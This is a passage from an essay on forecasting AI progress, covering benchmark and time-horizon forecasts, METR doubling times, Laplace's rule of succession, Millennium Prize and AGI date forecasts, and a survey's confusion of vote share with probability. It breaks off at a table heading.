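Better algorithms matter at least as much as compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that they have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some algorithms may only emerge in larger training runs, as Davidson points out in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Algorithmic progress might therefore slow if compute stopped growing.

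A measure can also become unreliable as capabilities increase. Time horizons have no maximum, but METR has a limited number of long tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the version of the test released that January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times, and the rest relied on estimates.

Trends speed up when a new source of improvement appears. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time companies introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI can also speed up its own development by doing some of the research.

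Some apparent speed-ups in a trend may come from the tasks used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid growth from GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes to the horizons of about an hour that models reached in early 2025.

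### Forecasts of five benchmarks for 2025

AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, asking them to forecast AI progress during 2025, according to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Most respondents were neither superforecasters nor senior experts. About 73% said they had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
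|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that models start with and 1 is a human expert's score.)

These forecasts were much better than assuming no change, which would have been 17 points too low on FrontierMath and 47 on Cybench. The respondents also estimated their own uncertainty reasonably well, as their 80% ranges contained the outcome 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

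The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because two errors offset each other, which makes the result less impressive. OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median from after it was about 10 points too high. Knowing about o3 made people's forecasts much more accurate.

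One reason for the overshoot may be that the 24% came from OpenAI's own evaluation. Epoch AI, whose evaluations settled the question, never measured more than about 18.7% for o3.

Epoch AI's reviewer had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50%, and thought even 75% was reasonable because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. That was a sensible inside-view argument, but models don't solve problems in order of how hard people find them.

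On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, some respondents forecast low scores because the test seemed hard, without extrapolating from past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might alarm regulators. This was plausible but seems to have lowered forecasts too much. The survey also listed the current record as 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, so anyone who knew about that result had a better starting point.

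For SWE-Bench Verified, respondents who expected fast progress said that reasoning models were well suited to coding, that companies were optimising for this test, and that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of their range. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. A forecaster can be right about why progress will be fast without knowing how fast it will be, and past scores may already reflect the same cause.

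Some respondents also started from o3's score of about 72%, but AI Digest didn't count it because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%.

Models can do many of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, without using the graphical interface. Respondents with low forecasts thought the test required visual skills that language models lacked, so knowing more about it would have helped them.

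General beliefs about the future of AI were less useful. People who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected this later, but were no more accurate.

### A forecast that failed within weeks

LEAP's experts were much less accurate about LiveCodeBench Pro. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, so the forecast was too low, though it's uncertain by how much.

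GPT-5.2's 33% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and the model solved five. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three, or 20%.

With so few problems, a model with a 14% chance of solving each one would still get five or more right about 5% of the time. Several companies release models and the problem set changes regularly, so there are many chances for a lucky score. The role of luck doesn't excuse the forecast, because the question is about the highest score and will resolve at 33% or more even if later results are worse. When a question depends on the highest score on a small test, forecasters should allow for some luck.

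### Time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026

In April and May 2026, LEAP respondents forecast when a model would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This reverses the earlier pattern, in which experts usually expected faster progress than superforecasters.

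LEAP also asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, about 8.4 months before the end of the year. With a doubling time of *d* months, the forecast is:

Horizon at the end of 2026 = 1.5 × 2^(8.4/*d*) hours

| Doubling time | End of 2026 | Date of an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |

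METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates are close to four months. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, so all three groups roughly matched the slower, seven-month trend, whether or not they had calculated it.

For the eight-hour question, though, both experts and superforecasters were more cautious than even the slower trend. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours sometime in 2030 implies a doubling time of about 29 to 39 months, while the superforecasters' answers imply 10 to 20 months. A slowdown that sharp needs an argument, such as that compute or algorithms will hit a limit.

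On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That one model had doubled the record less than three weeks into the survey, bringing it close to the panel's forecasts for December. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach eight hours in about February 2027. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 therefore looks closer than the experts' 2030, although the question hasn't resolved.

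The jump also shows why it is better to start a trend from a model's release date than from the forecast date. If the model behind the 1.5-hour record was two months old on 20 April, the seven-month trend gives 4.2 hours at the end of the year rather than 3.4.

METR's November update estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. LEAP's eight-hour question hasn't necessarily resolved, because that estimate is a 50% horizon on a new and harder set of tasks. METR finds similar growth rates for 50% and 80% horizons, so a forecaster can use the doubling time of one for the other, but not its starting level.

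### Choosing a doubling time

The doubling time depends on which years and which tasks the forecaster includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Models released since | Original tasks | Tasks from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(For the earliest models, METR reused its original measurements in both columns.)

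Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. A forecaster who compared GPT-5's old score with a newer model's score on the new tasks would mistake the effect of the task change for growth in capability.

The doubling time in METR's trend is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but one plausible type of error could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

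In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says he had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning, which might have produced a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, so progress did speed up, but by much less than the argument implied.

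Ajeya Cotra of METR was too cautious about 2026. In January, Cotra started from a 50% horizon of about five hours and used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours by December. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours. In February, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. (In March it corrected an error in its analysis, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.) Cotra then guessed, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

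Cotra concluded that the previous year's trend would have been a better guide than the previous seven years'. Horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, and extending that trend would have given 54 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to Cotra's first forecast than to either 54 or 100, but the tasks are different, so it can't show which forecast was right. It is still a reason not to discard a forecast completely after one surprising model, especially when the range around that model's score is so wide.

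### Is progress accelerating?

METR's 3.6-month doubling time is good evidence for a steeper trend than the original seven-month one, because it is based on models' performance on tasks, which is what a time-horizon question is about. It is less clear whether other recent evidence justifies an even steeper trend.

Part of that evidence is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

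OpenAI's loss may have fallen so fast because the company was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of data.

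Even if the acceleration in loss is real, it is a poor guide to time horizons. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same loss, despite being released almost three years apart. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, however, the 50% horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes to more than 3.5 hours. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not reflect.

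METR's researchers have noticed that the recent break in the loss trend doesn't appear in two capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their suggestion that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. That is only a hypothesis, but a forecaster shouldn't make a time-horizon trend seven times steeper just because loss is falling seven times faster.

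METR's study of Anthropic provides more direct evidence. METR saw internal data and estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt, for example, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

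Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's faster progress in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the gain may not repeat, and AI's help with research may be less important than METR thinks.

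A second possibility is that much of the gain was a single jump. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the public data also fit a large jump with Anthropic's Mythos models plus a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Whether the gain was a jump or a steeper trend matters more the further ahead one forecasts. A one-off doubling of the time horizon keeps it at twice the level of the old trend in every later year. Halving a seven-month doubling time puts it at 3.3 times that level after one year and about 11 times after two.

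There is some experimental evidence that newer models help researchers more. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a piece of AI training code, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot covered only one task, which had a clear score. AI research also involves choosing what to work on and waiting for experiments to run, so the whole process may speed up much less.

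### Evidence against a general acceleration

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

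This weakens the case for a faster trend across the industry, but not the evidence about Anthropic. It may also be out of date. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

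In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that time-horizon trends exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares horizons estimated from capability scores with Google's and OpenAI's own records of AI use. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Both sets of numbers could be right, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike many real projects.

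The acceleration may also be limited to work that is easy to check. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics. In METR's November tests, models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A fast trend on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence about how soon AI will be able to set a research agenda.

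### When to depart from the line

The default should be to extend the trend of the last year or two on the same measure, for about as long as that trend has already lasted. Before making the line steeper or flatter, a forecaster should ask:

1. Is the evidence about the quantity in the question? A new record on the same test is. Pretraining loss is only loosely connected to time horizons, and coding scores are only loosely connected to research judgement.
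2. Is the cause new? Companies were already optimising for SWE-Bench Verified before 2025, so that was a reason to expect the trend to continue rather than speed up.
3. Will it change the growth rate, or just the current level? After one unusually good model, it is safer to raise the starting point and keep the slope. Several models in a row, preferably from more than one company, are better evidence of a new slope.
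4. How large is the effect? If nobody can estimate it, the forecaster should widen the range in that direction instead of moving the median far.
5. Is a limit close enough to matter before the question resolves? A test near its maximum score is a good reason to flatten the line. A general feeling that progress can't go on like this isn't.

Based on these questions, a doubling time of about 3.6 months (tenfold growth) is a better forecast for METR's software tasks over the next year than the original seven months (a little more than threefold). The evidence from inside Anthropic justifies a wider range on the high side but not yet a steeper line, because METR's recent measurements already include the effect of AI research assistance on public models. The low end should still include the seven-month trend, since reinforcement learning may yet hit the compute limits that some people expected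 in 2026.

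## Forecasting a first-time achievement or its date

If something has never happened, its past frequency is zero, which is rarely a sensible forecast. People had this problem in 2022 when they wondered whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Anyone trying to predict the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can, has the same problem. The usual solution is to count how long people have tried without success and use that to estimate the chance of success in the next few years.

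### Laplace's rule

The standard formula goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose the achievement has the same unknown chance *p* of happening each year, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely to begin with. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* years without success is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of *p* gives:

Chance of *n* failures = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 1)

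By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *m* failures is 1 / (*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1), which is the chance that *m* more years pass without success, given that *n* already have. Subtracting this from 1 gives Laplace's rule:

Chance of success within *m* more years = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after ten years of failure, the chance of success is 8% in the next year and 48% within the next ten. After *n* years of failure, the median remaining wait is *n* + 1 years, so the rule in effect assumes that the search is about half over.

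For olympiad gold by 2025, as seen from 2022, *m* is 3, but *n* depends on the year we start counting from. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gives 66 years of failure and a forecast of 3/70, or about 4%. But hardly anybody spent those years trying to win the olympiad. In 2019 a group of researchers announced the IMO Grand Challenge, a project to build an AI that could win gold. Counting from then gives three years of failure and a forecast of 3/7, or about 43%.

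The choice of start date is another case of the reference-class problem, and here it changes the answer tenfold. The later start makes more sense, because a year in which nobody tried provides little evidence of how hard the task is. But 43% is also suspect, because when *n* is zero the rule gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year, even an attempt to build a time machine.

### Semi-informative priors

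Tom Davidson dealt with this problem in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Instead of accepting 50%, the forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, *f*, by looking at how often comparable projects succeed. The rule then becomes:

Chance of success within *m* more years = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

Setting *f* to 50% gives Laplace's rule back. For olympiad gold by 2025, other values give these forecasts:

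| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace) | 4.3% | 43% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 20% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 12% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 5.5% |

The choice of *f* matters a lot when counting from 2019 but hardly at all when counting from 1956, because 66 years of failure outweigh almost any starting opinion. For an ambitious project that serious people consider feasible, something like 5% or 10% seems more reasonable than 50%.

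Davidson was forecasting AGI. His comparisons included how often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures, and his central value for *f* was 1 in 300. When he counted calendar years from 1956, this gave about a 4% chance, as of 2020, of AGI by 2036. He also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years, since a year with thousands of researchers and large budgets offers more chances of success than a year in the 1970s. Combining these versions, he estimated about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

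The priors are "semi-informative" because they deliberately leave out any evidence about how close today's AI is to the goal. A forecaster can start from them and then ask an expert how close it is.

### Olympiad gold

AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The XPT had asked about this in 2022, and Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had each made a forecast earlier, in a public exchange in November 2021. They were arguing about how abruptly AI would improve, and they chose the olympiad as a test because their forecasts for it differed.

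| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Laplace's rule from 1956 | 4.3% | 0.92 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| XPT domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | at least 16% | at most 0.71 |
| Semi-informative prior from 2019, *f* = 10% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Laplace's rule from 2019 | 43% | 0.33 |

(Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts also covered the 2022 contest, which made success very slightly more likely.)

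A crude count from 2019 beat every forecaster, but this is weak evidence for the method because it is only one event, and 2019 is easier to choose as the starting point now than it was in 2022. The rule would also have given 43% to any other challenge that researchers announced in 2019, so a fair test would have to include those still unmet.

The superforecasters' 2.3% is harder to defend. It is lower than the forecast that counts from 1956, which already treats decades of neglect as failure. A forecast lower still needs specific evidence that the goal is out of reach, and in 2022 recent results on mathematics tests suggested the opposite.

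The date of AI's first gold at the International Math Olympiad became much easier to forecast as AI got closer to winning it. On 4 July 2025, about two weeks before the result, forecasters on Metaculus expected a publicly available language model to win gold around January 2026. The systems that won gold in July weren't yet public, so the forecast was for a slightly different event, but the forecasters clearly thought gold was months away rather than a decade.

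### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows better how experts handle an unprecedented event, because they forecast three dates and explained their reasons. The panel answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The table compares the median expert forecast with the results of Laplace's rule, counting from either 1956 or 2022, when Minerva showed that language models could do contest mathematics.

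| AI solves a problem, or substantially helps, by the end of... | Rule from 1956 | Rule from 2022 | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 33% | 10% |
| 2030 | 7% | 56% | 20% |
| 2040 | 18% | 79% | 60% |

The experts' median forecast was between the two counts at every date, but they disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. Those with high forecasts pointed to olympiad gold and rising scores on FrontierMath, and mostly ignored base rates or thought AI had made them irrelevant. Those with low forecasts stressed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems. They also doubted that olympiad results meant much, since a contest problem takes an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

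AI solved two of the problems within about fourteen months of the survey. In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version that a computer can check. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, followed in November. It is roughly 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports.

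The 10% forecast for 2027 was not necessarily far too low, because the question resolves on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which has a two-year rule. If people find a solution with AI's help, the full wording printed by Murphy and colleagues also requires a majority of five specialist mathematicians to agree that AI made an original and important contribution that would probably have been impossible without it.

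The rule doesn't require the institute to award the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 2026) described the fluid problem as "apparently" settled. A lenient judge might already accept that, or the institute's December statement on the Riemann hypothesis, as a credible report, while a strict judge would wait for the formal process. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2027, the institute could consider it in 2029, in time for the 2030 question. But in the only completed case, the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award. A similar delay would make the award too late for the 2030 question, leaving only the 2040 one.

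Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities cited the two-year rule as a reason to nearly rule out 2027 and 2030. Their answers for those years therefore partly reflect what they expected of a committee rather than of AI. The 2040 forecast is a better measure of expectations about AI, because a few years of delay hardly affect it. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would have solved at least one problem, with the formal requirements met, by then. That now looks much too cautious, and the forecasts of 30% or below from a quarter of the experts look even more so.

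Other forecasters didn't expect OpenAI's proof either. In November 2025, isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*, stood at 38%, with 230 forecasters. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work on its own and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 its forecasters gave a 39% chance of this before 2030. By June 2026, three months before OpenAI's proof, they had lowered it to 26.5%. Only 14 to 17 people took part, so a few opinions could account for the change, but the forecast moved in the wrong direction while AI was getting much better at mathematics.

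### Biology tests and OpenAI's risk levels

Some first-time achievements happen before anybody measures them. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters when an AI model would match a team of leading virologists on a written test. Both groups mostly expected this to take until 2030 or later. Testing then suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

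The biologists presumably knew the subject of the test better than anyone, but the question was about AI models, some of which already existed. Running the newest one on the test would have been more informative than any number of forecasts. For questions like this, it helps to find out when somebody last tested a current model before considering base rates.

Forecasters made a similar mistake in AI Digest's survey for 2025. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas during the year. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts and results:

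| Change in OpenAI's risk level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score on the three settled questions is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. Laplace's rule would have scored worse, at 0.44, because OpenAI's framework was about a year old at the time, and one year without the change in question gives a forecast of 1/3 for the next. So the forecasters knew something, at least about cybersecurity and autonomy, where the rise in risk follows from better coding and computer use.

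The respondents were wrong about the third area. Many correctly thought that models would struggle to come up with a novel threat, but the definition also covered helping people with little training, and OpenAI's models eventually met that part. When a question can resolve "yes" in two ways, the forecast should never be lower than the chance of the easier one. As with Cybench, some respondents also expected the company to avoid alarming announcements, which wrongly lowered their forecasts.

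### Dates for AGI

Experts' dates for AGI depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, most recently in the autumn of 2023. One version of its question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. Another version asked the same about every *occupation*, and the median answer was 2116.

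An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap has no obvious justification. The answers also changed over time, as the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. People who give a probability for a fixed year also tend to imply later dates than people who give a year for a fixed probability. Someone who quotes "the expert forecast" for AGI has usually picked one of these versions, perhaps without knowing the others exist.

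The results also depend on whom the survey reaches. About a year later, AI Digest ran a survey with the same definition as the "tasks" question, and half of its respondents expected such machines by 2030. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and the group was unusually worried about AI. The 17-year gap between their forecast and the researchers' is larger than most differences between experts and superforecasters.

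LEAP's newest dates come from April and May 2026. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, both on the assumption that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that panellists estimated the probability of such agreement before giving a year, and the median estimate was 80% in both groups.

To find the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not, we need the point where 80% of the conditional probability reaches 50%:

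0.80 × conditional probability = 0.50, so the conditional probability = 62.5%

The experts' conditional forecasts reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so they pass 62.5% around 2057. This estimate is rough because medians from different questions don't combine exactly. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic than they are. The definition is also demanding, requiring the system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of the panel must then agree that it does.

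Laplace's rule, counting from 1956, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2050, and Davidson's central value for *f* lowers it to 6%. The experts' answers imply about 40%. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but recent dates fit the old pattern of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 researchers' date for "tasks" and the LEAP experts' 2026 date were both 24 years away, and the superforecasters' date was 21 years away.

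The first real test of such beliefs comes in 2030, the deadline for an XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put this at 1% and the experts at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The ratio between the two forecasts is even larger than it was for olympiad gold. By 2026, however, superforecasters on LEAP were giving a higher probability than experts.

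#### Forecasts from models

Some forecasters build an explicit model instead of asking for a date. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published one in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. The model that replaced it that December forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than the first had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

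A three-year revision after eight months sounds bad, but it follows from how sensitive these models are. The April version gave substantial weight to the idea that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then:

Time for *k* doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) / 0.1 months

Ten doublings take 29 months under this assumption of accelerating progress and 45 months at a constant pace. The gap widens as more doublings are needed, because the accelerating total never exceeds 45 months while the constant-pace total keeps growing. It is hard to tell from past data which assumption is right, so a modest change of opinion can move the forecast date by years.

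The model is still more useful than a survey date, such as a median of 2050, because a reader who disagrees with the 10% can change it and see the effect on the forecast. But its output shouldn't count as independent evidence when its inputs are the same experts' guesses.

### How a vote share became a probability

LEAP's first survey asked experts what *percentage of LEAP panellists* would choose "rapid" in December 2030 as the best match for AI progress up to then, out of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid". In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days, weeks or months. The average expert answered 23%. LEAP's first report wrongly described this as a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario by 2030, and many readers took that to be the experts' view of fast AI progress.

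A share of votes and a probability are different things. If a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may well be 90%. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through what this does to the answers. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will say "rapid" anyway. The expected share of "rapid" votes is:

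0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Under these assumptions, an expert who believes the chance of rapid progress is 23% should answer 36%, and an expert who answers 23% believes the chance is only about 4%. Other assumptions about the panel would give other numbers, and the survey collected no data that would let a reader choose between the assumptions.

It is also unclear which question people answered. The description of the three scenarios was several pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. If many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, 23% might be close to what they believed after all.

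The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". The institute defended the question, arguing that a future vote can be scored but a private opinion about whether progress was "rapid" can't. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate them. Titotal proposes asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the vote, so that researchers learn what people believe and can still score their forecasts. That seems right, and it would take respondents only a minute.

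The AGI question from 2026 is better in this respect because forecasters estimate the probability that a majority will agree. But they are still forecasting a vote, and a panel might recognise AGI several years late or never agree on it.

### What to ask an expert about a first

Experts can add most to Laplace's rule by knowing who is working on the problem, how seriously, and how much is left to do. On the Millennium question, this was more useful than knowledge of mathematics. Hassabis's remark at the start of 2025 put a solution about a year and a half away, and press reports later linked it to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI, a different company from his, solved that problem twenty months after the remark. Hassabis may have been lucky, but the forecasters who took him seriously were closer than those who dismissed him. One LEAP expert relied instead on the president of the Clay Mathematics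 Institute, who understands the difficulty of these problems as well as almost anyone and had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to them.

Even insiders can't always tell how near they are to a result. When OpenAI started its new model on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September 2026, it didn't expect to solve any of them, researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI made the attempt because of rumours that others had already succeeded. By then, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who knew about that collaboration in early 2026 had a good reason to forecast a probability well above the base rate,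 but almost nobody on a forecasting panel would have known about it.

An expert's date for an achievement is worth much less when nobody is close to it. The expert has no news of anyone getting close to draw on, the date shifts by decades with the wording of the question, and experts have no record of success with such dates. For a question like AGI by 2035, it is more useful to ask the expert which specific abilities are still missing and who has made progress on them, and to forecast those abilities one at a time.

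For a nearer achievement, a reasonable procedure is to count the years from when serious work began, use a first-year chance of 5% to 10%, and then adjust for what insiders report. In 2022 that would have given a 12% to 20% chance of olympiad gold by 2025. A credible team with partial results is a reason to go higher, and OpenAI had announced in February 2022 that its system could solve a few olympiad problems. To justify going below the range, a forecaster would have had to name an obstacle that three more years of work were unlikely to remove.

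## Forecasting revenue, adoption, productivity and jobs

An AI system may be able to do a job long before it changes how people do it. Suppose a system reads chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist. A regulator still has to approve it, and the hospital has to know who is liable if it misses a tumour. It must also work reliably on the hospital's own scanners, save more than it costs, and fit into the way staff divide and check their work. AI researchers know a lot about the accuracy, but other people know more about the rest:

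| Obstacle | Who is likely to know about it |
|---|---|
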